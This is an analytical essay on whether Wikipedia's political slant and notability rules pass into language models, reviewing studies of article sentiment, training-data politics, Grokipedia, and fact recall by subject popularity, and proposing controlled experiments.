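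Wikipedia articles with more revisions were closer to neutral, but longer articles were more biased. Doubling an article's length increased the measured bias about twice as much as doubling its number of revisions reduced it.

Counting phrases is a crude method because some of the 1,000 phrases, such as "Saddam Hussein" and "Endangered Species Act", have no alternative, so articles on those subjects can hardly avoid them. However, Greenstein and Zhu got similar results using only the 638 phrases that have a substitute. A bigger problem is that both studies use articles from 2012 or earlier, before Donald Trump became president and editors started arguing over how to cover him.

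### Sentiment towards politicians

A newer measure looks at how Wikipedia writes about particular people. Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, took 1,628 political terms from existing lists. Most were names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations. The method had three steps:

1. Find every paragraph that mentions one of the terms in a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2022.
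2. Take up to 200 of these paragraphs for each term, and have GPT-3.5 label the sentiment towards the person or organisation as positive, neutral or negative.
3. Count these labels as 1, 0 and −1, and compare the averages for left-leaning and right-leaning terms.

As a check, he applied the method to names that almost everyone would rate the same way. Nelson Mandela came out positive and Joseph Goebbels negative.

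Wikipedia articles described left-leaning figures more positively than right-leaning ones in most groups: American presidents, Supreme Court justices, senators, representatives, governors, journalists and news organisations, and prime ministers of nine Western countries. Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate. Paragraphs about right-leaning figures more often expressed anger or disgust, and those about left-leaning figures more often expressed joy.

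The pattern didn't hold for members of the British parliament, where the difference was borderline significant but negligible in size, or for American think tanks, where there was no difference. He suggests that British politics is less polarised than American politics and that think tanks provoke weaker feelings than journalists do.

The British result counts against the idea that editors simply dislike the right, because they should then dislike British Conservatives too. The result for prime ministers fits that idea better, but that group is much smaller, so a few people can move its average. For example, it includes Silvio Berlusconi, and any accurate account of his career mentions his conviction for tax fraud.

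*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, the audit with four language models as judges, covered 1,394 government members from around the world. The researchers placed each member politically using experts' assessments of the member's party. On a five-point scale, the judges rated Wikipedia's treatment of members 0.08 points more favourable for each standard deviation of additional party support for LGBT equality, and 0.04 points more favourable for the same increase in support for immigration. A party's position on the economy made no significant difference. All nine political dimensions together, with allowance for differences between the judges, explained only about 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's ratings.

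These numbers depend heavily on which model judges the articles. Anthropic's Claude rated 35% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, while DeepSeek's model rated 90% neutral. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with those of human readers. Still, the audit suggests that Wikipedia's lean outside American politics is small and mostly concerns social questions.

### Sanger, Wales and the choice of baseline

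Wikipedia's two co-founders disagree about whether any of this amounts to bias. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?*, Larry Sanger argues that the left has come to dominate the site, which he also calls the voice of the establishment. He considers an article neutral if a well-informed reader can't tell which side its writers take on a controversial question. He wants articles to present several points of view and let readers decide.

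Jimmy Wales rejects the idea that "woke activists" have taken over Wikipedia. He defends its article on Donald Trump, whose introduction mentions false statements, accusations of racism and a poor ranking among historians. He says it's "not our fault" if readers come away with a negative view of Trump.

Wikipedia's due weight rule and Sanger's test are partly different. An article that accurately summarises mostly critical sources can satisfy due weight, but readers may well be able to guess what its writers think of the subject, in which case it fails Sanger's test.

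Wales and Sanger also disagree about how Wikipedia's editors rate sources. The editors keep a list that rates publications they often discuss. According to Reason, they rate the Associated Press and Reuters generally reliable, and the Daily Caller and The Federalist generally unreliable. They also treat some left-wing publications with caution, such as Daily Kos and CounterPunch, but they have marked far more right-wing ones as questionable. Wales attributes this difference to quality, and suggests that right-wing billionaires should fund some better media. Sanger thinks editors have assumed that all the responsible people are on one side.

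This leaves at least three explanations for a difference in sentiment. Editors may write more harshly about right-wing politicians than their sources do. The sources they accept may be harsher than the press as a whole. Or these politicians may have done more things that any fair writer would describe negatively.

Betty Wills, a Wikipedia editor who describes herself as a centrist, wanted to add that two Republican senators who were present denied hearing Trump use a vulgar term for Haiti and El Salvador. Another editor refused because most reliable sources reported the remark as fact. The resulting text depended on three things that are hard to separate: what Trump had said, how the press reported it, and whether an editor thought the denials deserved a mention.

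Rozado considers a related objection, that conservatives may express more negative emotions, which articles then report. He answers that other research disputes this, and that he told GPT-3.5 to rate the treatment of the person, not the person's own statements. But his answer doesn't account for conduct, because a sentence reporting that a governor took bribes is negative about the governor however neutrally an editor writes it.

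Researchers could isolate the editors' contribution by checking whether each paragraph is harsher than the publications it cites. They could isolate the effect of source choice by comparing the cited publications with a wider sample of the press, including publications that editors reject. The effect of politicians' conduct is the hardest to isolate, but researchers could at least match similar events, such as convictions of Democratic and Republican politicians for the same offence.

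Wikipedia's slant can pass to a model whichever explanation is right, because the model learns from the same words either way. But the choice of baseline does affect whether Wikipedia's contribution is distinctive. In *Grokipedia* (2025), a commentary written before that site's launch, Yasseri argues that Wikipedia's coverage reflects the biases of the media and academia. Models also train directly on news articles and academic papers, so they could pick up the same biases there.

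### The comparison with OpenAI's embeddings

Rozado also tested whether Wikipedia's associations appear in an OpenAI model. He used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The value is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

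He first made embeddings from Wikipedia alone and measured how close the political terms were to 878 positive and 878 negative words. In most groups, the left-leaning terms were closer to the positive words and the right-leaning terms closer to the negative ones. He then repeated this with OpenAI's embeddings and compared the results. In the report, he described the correlation as mild to moderate. Later, in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, he called it "a slight similarity".

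He argues that if one influenced the other, Wikipedia must have influenced OpenAI's model, because OpenAI's models could hardly have shaped Wikipedia's text in 2022. That is reasonable, but he acknowledges that something else may have influenced both. If newspapers often mention a senator near the word "scandal", Wikipedia's editors will probably write about the scandal, and a model trained on newspapers will associate the two even without Wikipedia in its training data.

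Researchers could test this by making another set of embeddings from newspapers and comparing it with OpenAI's. If newspapers matched equally well, there would be no reason to single out Wikipedia. If Wikipedia's associations still predicted OpenAI's after controlling for those in newspapers, the case for transmission would be stronger.

The report also treats the embeddings as a component of ChatGPT, but they came from text-embedding-3-large, a separate product that developers use for tasks such as search. Its associations may differ from the chatbot's, and they are weak evidence of how the chatbot would describe a senator to a user.

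He mentions a further difficulty for his own argument. In tests of political orientation, base models don't seem to have strong preferences, while post-trained assistants do. If the lean came mainly from Wikipedia's text, base models should already show it. But base models are hard to test because they often don't answer the question.

### Political text in training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined training text directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They chose three models whose published training data overlapped as little as possible: Olmo 3, Falcon2, and Pythia, which was trained on the Pile.

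The researchers randomly sampled each collection, except for one post-training set small enough to process in full. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text. This gave them about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining data, and between 145,000 and 224,000 from each of the others. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When one model labeled a document left-leaning and the other right-leaning, the researchers used Gemma's label.

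They tested this classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had labelled. It correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from Olmo's training data, it correctly identified 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. Since it missed left-leaning documents more often, the true imbalance may be larger than the figures below.

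| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile, deduplicated | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
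| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

More than nine-tenths of each collection is neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six.

The last column compares the text with the models' own answers. Ceron and colleagues asked the models about 239 policy statements from European websites that help people choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers per combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They grouped the results into eight issues, including welfare, migration, the environment, and law and order.

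GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each document in the training data supported or opposed a policy on these issues. Where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against,

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

Across the eight issues, the stances in the training data closely matched those of the models, with an average correlation of 0.88. The models mostly favoured more welfare, environmental protection and minority rights, and mostly opposed free-market policies and limits on migration. The exception was Pythia, which slightly favoured limits on migration although its training data leaned the other way. Its correlation of 0.66 wasn't statistically significant, partly because it gave so many invalid answers.

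Ceron and colleagues say plainly that this is correlation and not causation. Each correlation also rests on only eight points. A further problem is that the pretraining collections are so similar that a model's answers can't show which of them it learned from. RefinedWeb's stances correlate with the Pile's at 0.997, and Falcon2's correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.88. Those two numbers limit how far apart Falcon2 and the Pile can be. Their correlation must be at least

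0.88 × 0.997 − √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.997²)) ≈ 0.84

The Pile therefore matches Falcon2 better than it matches Pythia, even though Pythia, not Falcon2, was trained on it. A high correlation would be expected if the models learned their politics from their data, but also if most large collections of English text and most models lean the same way, for whatever reason.

### Post-training data

The example answers used in Olmo 3's post-training are the most one-sided of the six collections, with more than six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. On five of the eight issues, their stance is significantly stronger than that of the pretraining data.

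One possible reason is that the classifier could easily count an assistant's refusal to write something offensive as left-leaning. The keywords for two of the common topics in this collection include "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", so some documents may contain such refusals. A developer might include them for reasons unrelated to party politics or Wikipedia.

Ceron and colleagues argue that the models' politics mostly formed before post-training, because the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 afterwards. But correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are, so it wouldn't change if post-training doubled every one of them. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, but much more weakly. So pretraining may have set the direction, and post-training may have either added much of the strength or just made the model answer more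 consistently.

### Text with little or no Wikipedia

These collections also provide an imperfect test of whether Wikipedia is the main source of the lean. RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, reportedly leaves out Wikipedia's own site, yet it has 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.77 in Dolma 3, which includes the official Wikipedia download. If Wikipedia were the main source, RefinedWeb should lean left less than Dolma 3 does.

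Wikipedia's articles are also too few to explain much of the lean in Dolma 3. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.042% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture. Even if they supplied 0.1% of the documents in the sample and every one leaned left, removing them would lower the left-leaning share only from 3.84% to 3.74%, and the ratio of left- to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to 1.72.

The Pile has the largest share of Wikipedia among the pretraining collections and also the highest ratio, as one would expect if Wikipedia affected the ratio. However, Ceron and colleagues sampled the deduplicated version, which presumably lost the extra copies of Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's share would be closer to the 0.8% it has by size. The Pile also differs from RefinedWeb in many other ways. Running the classifier on the Pile's Wikipedia articles alone would show whether they lean more than the rest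 of the collection.

RefinedWeb probably contains some Wikipedia text, through mirrors and quotations, and Falcon2 may have trained on Wikipedia itself. A table by Ceron and colleagues lists Reddit, Hacker News, arXiv and books among Falcon2's other sources, but not Wikipedia. However, the table also leaves Wikipedia unmarked for Pythia, though the Pile contains it. The row may cover only copies that developers added separately, so a blank is weak evidence that a model never trained on Wikipedia. RefinedWeb is also an incomplete guide to what Falcon2 learned from, because Falcon2 had these other sources.

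News is a more plausible source of the lean than Wikipedia, if only because there is more of it. As a second check on their classifier, the researchers counted documents from 94 popular American news sites. They labelled a site left-leaning if more of its articles leaned left than right, which gave 74 left-leaning sites and 20 right-leaning ones. The left-leaning sites supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3, and the right-leaning ones 0.20%. The left-leaning share is about ten times the generous estimate for Wikipedia. The split partly reflects the make-up of the list, and a left-leaning site publishes plenty of neutral articles. But training on these pages exposes a model to a lot of the journalism that Wikipedia's editors cite.

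The comparison can't rule out a smaller effect. Wikipedia might add to a lean that a model would have anyway, or matter mainly for politicians the press rarely covers. It could also have more influence per token than other text if models learn to rely on it.

Rozado measured how Wikipedia writes about politicians, while Ceron and colleagues measured whether text and model outputs favour particular policies. Wikipedia's articles rarely argue for more welfare spending, so a model could learn a slightly warmer tone towards Democratic senators from them but learn its stance on welfare from other text. To connect the two results, a study would have to show that a slant about politicians leads to a slant on policies.

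### What Grokipedia changed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a supposedly less biased alternative to Wikipedia, with articles by its model Grok. Before the launch, Yasseri expected it to reproduce the biases Musk complains about, because models like Grok train on the same kinds of text, including Wikipedia itself.

Articles on politicians gave a different result. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians, 1,162 in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean was the difference between these probabilities, averaged over its sentences.

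In February, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democratic biographies hardly differed on average, with 53% leaning further right on Grokipedia. The researchers also used voting records to place 1,022 of the politicians on a scale from liberal to conservative. In both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography's author seemed. The effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia, so its biographies of the most liberal politicians leaned further left than Wikipedia's.

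For example, Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia's sentence only reports the signing, while Grokipedia's begins by calling him a longstanding pro-life advocate. The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

As Koch and Posztos acknowledge, the classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's position, which is its main weakness. In that example, DeWine may well be a longstanding opponent of abortion, and a neutral writer might mention it. Some of Grokipedia's apparent lean could therefore come from saying more about what politicians believe.

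*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* asked its judges about favourable and unfavourable treatment. They rated Grokipedia more favourable to politicians whose parties are on the economic right, by 0.22 points per standard deviation, and less favourable to supporters of LGBT equality. Political positions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings, compared with 6% for Wikipedia. All four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, though the difference was small in Grok's ratings.

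Not everything changed. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) reports that articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories mostly kept the same narrative structure, meaning who does what to whom. The main differences were in evaluative language, which was generally more moralised and more focused on conflict. (American politics may be an exception, since *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* summarises that part of the results as more praise and less emphasis on controversy.)

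In articles that draw on Wikipedia's, Grok kept much of the story but changed the judgements. If training on Wikipedia had fixed Wikipedia's judgements in Grok, one would expect Grok to repeat them, especially in these articles. xAI could apparently override whatever slant Grok learned from Wikipedia.

It's less clear how this happened. xAI may have used post-training or instructions for writing the articles, or the articles may draw on different sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites *What did Elon change?* (2025) among studies that found more use of unreliable sources in Grokipedia, especially in articles on politics and controversial subjects. None of this shows how Grok describes politicians in answer to ordinary questions.

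Other researchers have changed models' politics on purpose. Ceron and colleagues mention several attempts, including one by Feng and colleagues in 2023, and describe the shifts as slight. These attempts show that a developer can shift a model's political slant, but not that Wikipedia caused the slant models already had.

### An experiment on slant

Researchers would have to change only Wikipedia's slant to settle whether models learn their political slant from it. They could swap the tone of its articles on Democratic politicians with that of its articles on comparable Republicans, keeping the facts, length and sources the same, and delete copies of Wikipedia from the other web pages in the training data.

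They would need to vary the news as well, since newspapers are the main rival explanation. That requires four models, with the same neutral text replacing the news in two of them:

| | News included | News removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia as it is | Model A | Model B |
| Wikipedia with the slant reversed | Model C | Model D |

If A describes Democrats more warmly than C does, Wikipedia's slant affects a model even when it also trains on news. If only B and D differ, models can learn the slant from Wikipedia but normally learn it from the press anyway. If neither pair differs, Wikipedia's tone has no measurable effect on how these models describe politicians.

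To check for a general attitude towards a party, the researchers should leave half of the politicians' articles unchanged in all four versions. Asking about the eight policy issues would show whether the attitude extended to policies. They should test the base models, then test them again after identical post-training, because training for neutral answers could hide a slant or remove it.

Koch and Posztos matched 98,013 Grokipedia biographies with Wikipedia's, which seems to make Grokipedia a convenient source of articles with a different slant. If one model were trained on each encyclopedia, though, a difference between the models would be hard to interpret, because the articles also differ in length, facts and sources.

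The main practical difficulty is that Wikipedia's slant is small, so chance differences between training runs could easily be larger than its effect. Researchers could start by heavily exaggerating the slant and giving Wikipedia the 4.5% share of the training mixture that Meta gave it for LLaMA. If that had no effect, they could stop. Otherwise, they could reduce the slant to its real size and Wikipedia's share to the 0.04% it had in Olmo 3, and see whether any effect remained.

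## Notability: whether models know only what has an article

Wikipedia can affect how a model describes a politician only if the politician has an article. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject usually gets an article only after independent publications have covered it in detail, so most people, companies and places don't have one. If models could describe only what Wikipedia covers, they would all have the same gaps.

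Models clearly know about subjects that have no Wikipedia article. In a 2026 test, about 43% of the subjects that one model chose to write about had none. Models also fail to recall many facts that Wikipedia contains. Their recall depends largely on how often a fact appears in the training text. A Wikipedia article adds to those appearances, but nobody seems to have measured how much difference the article alone makes to recall.

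### Donna Strickland's rejected draft

Donna Strickland, a Canadian physicist, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics for her work on chirped pulse amplification, a way of producing very intense laser pulses. She had no Wikipedia article on the morning of the announcement, though two people had tried to write one. Editors deleted the first attempt in 2014 as a copyright violation, according to *What Donna Strickland can teach us about the media and ourselves* (2018), an article in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors. A new user submitted a draft in March 2018, and a volunteer reviewer turned it down on May 23.

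The reviewer, who edits under the name Bradv, later explained his decision in *Strickland incident* (Bradv, 2018). He wrote that the draft described Strickland as an associate professor, a co-inventor of the technique and a fellow of the Optical Society. It cited three sources: her 1985 paper with Gérard Mourou, a biography published by the Optical Society, and a profile on her university's website. None was independent of her. Bradv thought she might well be notable but that the draft hadn't shown it.

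Accounts of the draft differ slightly. Fortune's *How we can all fix Wikipedia's lack of female representation* (2018) reports that the draft listed four major awards and her term as president of the Optical Society. Bradv counts three awards and mentions the presidency only as a detail in the society's biography.

It is debatable whether he applied the rules correctly. Under Wikipedia's separate notability guideline for academics, a fellowship of a major scholarly society can be enough if the society awards it very selectively. Several senior administrators told Bradv that the Optical Society was a reliable source and that academics didn't need independent ones. He replied that the general requirement for independent evidence applies to every article. The May 2024 version of the guideline for academics supports the administrators on one point. Editors may use a society's own publications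 to confirm that someone is a fellow or has been its president, but not to judge whether the society is prestigious. If editors accepted the Optical Society as a major one, Strickland would qualify under that version both as a fellow and as a former president.

Notability also depends on which sources exist, not on which ones a draft cites. But in practice, reviewers assess what the author has submitted, and when Bradv wrote, they had no duty to look for more. About 4,000 drafts were waiting for review, with a delay of over two months. Strickland's draft had waited almost that long, and its author never returned to improve it. Bradv regrets not spending a few more minutes looking for sources himself.

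So a subject can pass the test and still have no article because nobody has written one. Wiki Education's *Help ensure women like Donna Strickland are represented on Wikipedia* (2018) describes this as the biggest barrier for women scientists. The organisation, which helps teachers set Wikipedia articles as coursework, found that 12 of the 91 scientists who had won Nobel Prizes since 2007 had no article until their prize was announced. Bradv cites a higher figure, over a third of all laureates since 2001, but that period includes Wikipedia's first years, when it had few articles about anyone.

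### What a missing article removes

If a subject has no Wikipedia article, the training data also lacks the copies on mirror sites, other people's summaries of the article, and any questions and answers that developers would have generated from it. Facts about the subject therefore appear less often, and the model is less likely to recall them.

Strickland's case also shows why this is hard to test. She had an article within 90 minutes of the announcement, and newspapers around the world were writing about her. A model trained on text from 2019 can probably answer more questions about her than one trained on text from 2017. The new article may have helped, but the news stories alone could explain the improvement.

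The same problem affects almost any comparison between subjects with and without articles. Subjects with an article have usually already been written about elsewhere, and a subject without one may still have plenty of text about it. Strickland's paper, university profile and society biography all existed before the prize, and a model could have learned from them.

### Recall and frequency

Researchers first measured the link between frequency and recall on models that are now several generations old. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two standard question sets. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Of the 300 such documents they checked for one set, a third contained enough information to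 answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data had about ten documents relevant to each question, and more than 55% when it had about 10,000. People who could look at the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the questions about rarer facts weren't simply harder.

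Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice on C4's web pages, the second time after deleting all the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model already got most of them wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training, but that probably explains only a small part of the drop.

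The experiment shows that a model needs documents about a fact to learn it. But the researchers deleted relevant pages of every kind, so the experiment can't show how a Wikipedia article's contribution compares with that of any other page.

Their figures do allow a rough estimate of what an article might add. BLOOM gained about 30 points as the number of documents rose a thousandfold, or 10 points for each tenfold increase. If n documents outside Wikipedia mention a fact, and an article and its copies add k more, then

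gain in accuracy ≈ 10 × log₁₀((n + k) / n) points

If ten other documents mention a fact, a single copy of an article would add about 0.4 points, and ten copies would add 3. If a thousand other documents mention it, ten copies would add only 0.04. These estimates apply an average across many questions to individual facts, but the threshold experiments suggest that a model learns each fact more suddenly. Still, the estimates suggest that a missing article matters most for subjects that few other pages mention, and that most of the effect would come from copies.

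In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views to estimate how much people write about a subject. They used Wikidata, a database connected to Wikipedia, to generate PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The best of ten models, a late version of GPT-3, got 35% right overall but only 19% on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A far smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, got 16% on those questions. The advantage of larger models was mostly on popular subjects.

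Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often guess a person's country from their name. When asked what colour something is, models tended to give the most common answer, such as red.

Every subject in PopQA has a Wikipedia article, since otherwise it would have no page views. The test therefore can't measure what models know about subjects without one. But the results show that having an article is far from enough for a model to know a subject. OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 on 3.4 passes over English Wikipedia, and this later version still wrongly answered four-fifths of the questions about the least popular subjects.

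Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, tested 16 models on 18,000 questions and also found that they did worse on less popular subjects.

### Models trained only on Wikipedia

Searching a model's training text for a subject's name can miss mentions of the subject and return text about something else. In the Wikipedia article on the American football player Josh Allen, "Buffalo" sometimes means his team and sometimes the city, and other sentences just refer to "the team". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million subjects in English Wikipedia. They did this by following hyperlinks, working out from context which subject a name refers to, and matching pronouns and descriptions to names elsewhere in the article.

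They then trained 12 models on this text alone. The models have 170 million to 1 billion parameters, and each was trained for one to six passes over Wikipedia. The table compares these models' accuracy on PopQA with that of other small models, which were trained on web pages and other sources.

| Model | All questions | Questions whose subject and answer often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt, up to 1 billion parameters | 7.4% | 66% |
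| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion | 14.9% | 73% |

Even a model trained only on Wikipedia answered just 7.4% of questions about subjects that have Wikipedia articles. The two best models in the table did better mainly on rare facts. They may have learned these facts from other websites, but they also had far more training, and the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

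Gottesman and colleagues found that the best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer. This count predicted correct answers better than page views or the number of passages about the subject alone, including for models trained on more than Wikipedia. The notability guideline doesn't restrict mentions within other articles, so a model may answer questions fairly well about a physicist without her own article if articles about her invention, her university and her prizes connect her name with the relevant facts.

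How a fact is mentioned may matter too. For facts that came up more than about ten times, the questions the model got right had a slightly higher proportion of passages that gave both names rather than a pronoun or an alias. That could reduce the advantage of having an article, since many sentences in a biography refer to its subject as "he" or "she". But this is only a correlation, and the researchers suggest testing it by replacing pronouns with names in the training text.

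Frequency also doesn't guarantee that a model will remember a fact. As training continued, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts that came up fewer than ten times and forgot some that came up more than a thousand times.

### Encyclopedias written from memory

Tests like PopQA cover only the subjects that researchers choose to ask about. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, let the models choose. The procedure works like this:

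1. Ask a model to write an encyclopedia article from memory about a starting subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to other subjects.
2. Merge links that refer to the same subject, and have the model discard those too general for an article, such as "engineer".
3. Ask the model to write an article about each remaining subject, then repeat the process with the links in those articles.

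OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 120,000 each. None of them could look anything up.

The researchers used another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to extract up to ten claims from each article in a sample. It checked the claims first against Wikipedia and then against pages from 133 reputable websites, excluding Wikipedia and its mirrors. In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, 433 were about subjects with no Wikipedia article.

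| Subjects in the sample | Checked against | Subjects with usable evidence | Claims supported | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an article | Wikipedia | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| With an article | Other websites | 468 | 55.8% | 0.8% | 43.5% |
| Without an article | Other websites | 311 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Saeed and Razniewski report the first and third rows. The second comes from subtracting the subjects without articles from their results for the whole sample.

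When checked against the same websites, GPT-5-mini's claims were supported about equally often whether or not the subject had a Wikipedia article. This counts against the idea that a model needs an article to know about a subject. But the model chose the subjects itself, so those it knew nothing about never entered the sample. The 311 subjects without articles also had to have pages on reputable websites, which probably makes them unusually well documented.

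The 43% figure may also be too high. The researchers searched Wikipedia for each subject's name, so they could have missed subjects that it covers under another name or inside a broader article. GPT-5-mini may also have invented some of the subjects. Still, 311 of the 1,000 subjects had no article of their own but had usable evidence on other websites, so a large share of what the model wrote about is probably outside Wikipedia.

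Saeed and Razniewski argue that the model mostly knows what it is talking about, even on obscure subjects, because so few of its claims are contradicted. This is weak evidence, because a website can contradict an invented birth year only by giving the real one, and few websites do so for obscure people. Among subjects with Wikipedia articles, the share of supported claims fell from 94% for those one link away from Bush to 56% for those six links away. Models do badly on questions about obscure subjects, so many of the claims that nobody could check are probably wrong.

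### Whether models miss the same things

All three models started from Vannevar Bush, but only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three collections of 120,000 articles. These shared subjects make up about 17% of each model's list and 7.3% of the distinct subjects across all three. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models contain different knowledge.

The subjects a model brings up are only a small part of what it knows. GPT-5-mini, for example, wrote almost 900,000 more articles after its first 120,000. Three models could write about different subjects and still have the same gaps in their knowledge. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask every model about the same subjects, including those that only one of them had written about.

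Of the subjects that all three models chose, 94% had Wikipedia articles, compared with 71% to 72% in samples of each model's own subjects. Training on the same Wikipedia could produce this pattern, but so could training on similar web pages, because widely discussed subjects also tend to have articles.

The web as a whole is probably a simpler explanation than Wikipedia for the gaps that models share. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections by how many relevant documents each had for a set of trivia questions. When the questions were ranked by that number, the correlations among the four collections other than Wikipedia were between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Wikipedia's correlations with those four were slightly lower, between 0.87 and 0.91. Models trained on any of these collections would therefore struggle with much the same questions, even without an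 official copy of Wikipedia. Some of the similarity may still come from Wikipedia text inside the other collections.

If models gave the same wrong answer, that would be better evidence of a common source than if they all failed to answer, but only if the answer was an unlikely guess. Two models that both wrongly answer "red" may be guessing the most common colour. Researchers could look for a strange error, such as a wrong birthplace that stayed in a Wikipedia article for years and appeared elsewhere only in copies of it. If models from several companies repeated the error, they probably learned it from Wikipedia or one of those copies.

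### A dataset built from vital articles

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "vital articles" on topics they think every encyclopedia should cover. Its five levels range from 10 articles to 50,000. Hugging Face's *SYNTH* (2025), an article by the dataset's developers, describes training data generated mainly from those 50,000 articles, less than 1% of English Wikipedia. The developers added material in specialised fields such as physics, chemistry and law.

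The developers used small language models to turn the articles into questions with reasoning and answers, editing tasks, creative writing and conversations. They added arithmetic problems based on about 3,000 exercises, then trained two models, with 321 million and 56 million parameters, on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this data. They report that the larger model was the best of its size on several standard tests.

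A selection like this can fix the problem of too little repetition. If all 200 billion tokens came from the 50,000 articles, each article would account for 4 million tokens of training. The true figure is lower because the total includes other material, but for comparison, Olmo 3's pretraining included only about 600 tokens for each Wikipedia or Wikibooks document it used. Even a small model has a good chance of learning facts from the selected articles when they are repeated so often and in so many forms.

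But a subject enters the selection only if it passes the notability test and editors then consider it one of the 50,000 most important. A model trained on this data will learn about other subjects only if the selected articles or the added material mention them. The developers would hardly find such gaps with their tests, because they built their own memory test from the same set of Wikipedia articles.

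Part of the dataset trains models to answer from documents they are given, which could make up for some of what they don't know. Mallen and colleagues found that this helps most with obscure subjects. When they gave a model with 2.7 billion parameters one relevant paragraph from Wikipedia, it did better than GPT-3 on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. But their system searched only a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Strickland's article was two months old by then, so a copy from September would not have included it. A system that searches the whole web wouldn't depend on Wikipedia's notability guideline in this way.

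### A matched test

To measure what an article adds, researchers need to compare subjects that are equally well covered elsewhere. Suppose two physicists are about the same age and work in the same field, and a model's training data contains 30 documents about each, not counting Wikipedia and its copies. Only one of them has an article. If the model consistently answers questions about the physicist with an article more accurately across many such pairs, the article probably helps.

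None of these studies makes that comparison. LLMpedia comes closest, because it includes subjects with and without articles, but Saeed and Razniewski didn't match the two groups by how often other training documents mention them.

Researchers could run the test on a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. They could use declined drafts to find people without articles, and count the training documents that connect each person with facts such as an employer or a birthplace. If an article raised accuracy from 25% to 28%, in line with the rough estimate for ten copies, they would need about 3,400 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

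Matching can't remove every difference, because editors may choose people whose lives are better documented or easier to describe. Random selection would solve this. Wiki Education already helps teachers assign articles to students, so researchers could list scientists who qualify for an article and pick half of them at random for students to write about. A year or two later, they could ask newly trained models about everyone on the list. Comparing the two halves would show the full effect of an article, including any copies, summaries and news stories it leads to.

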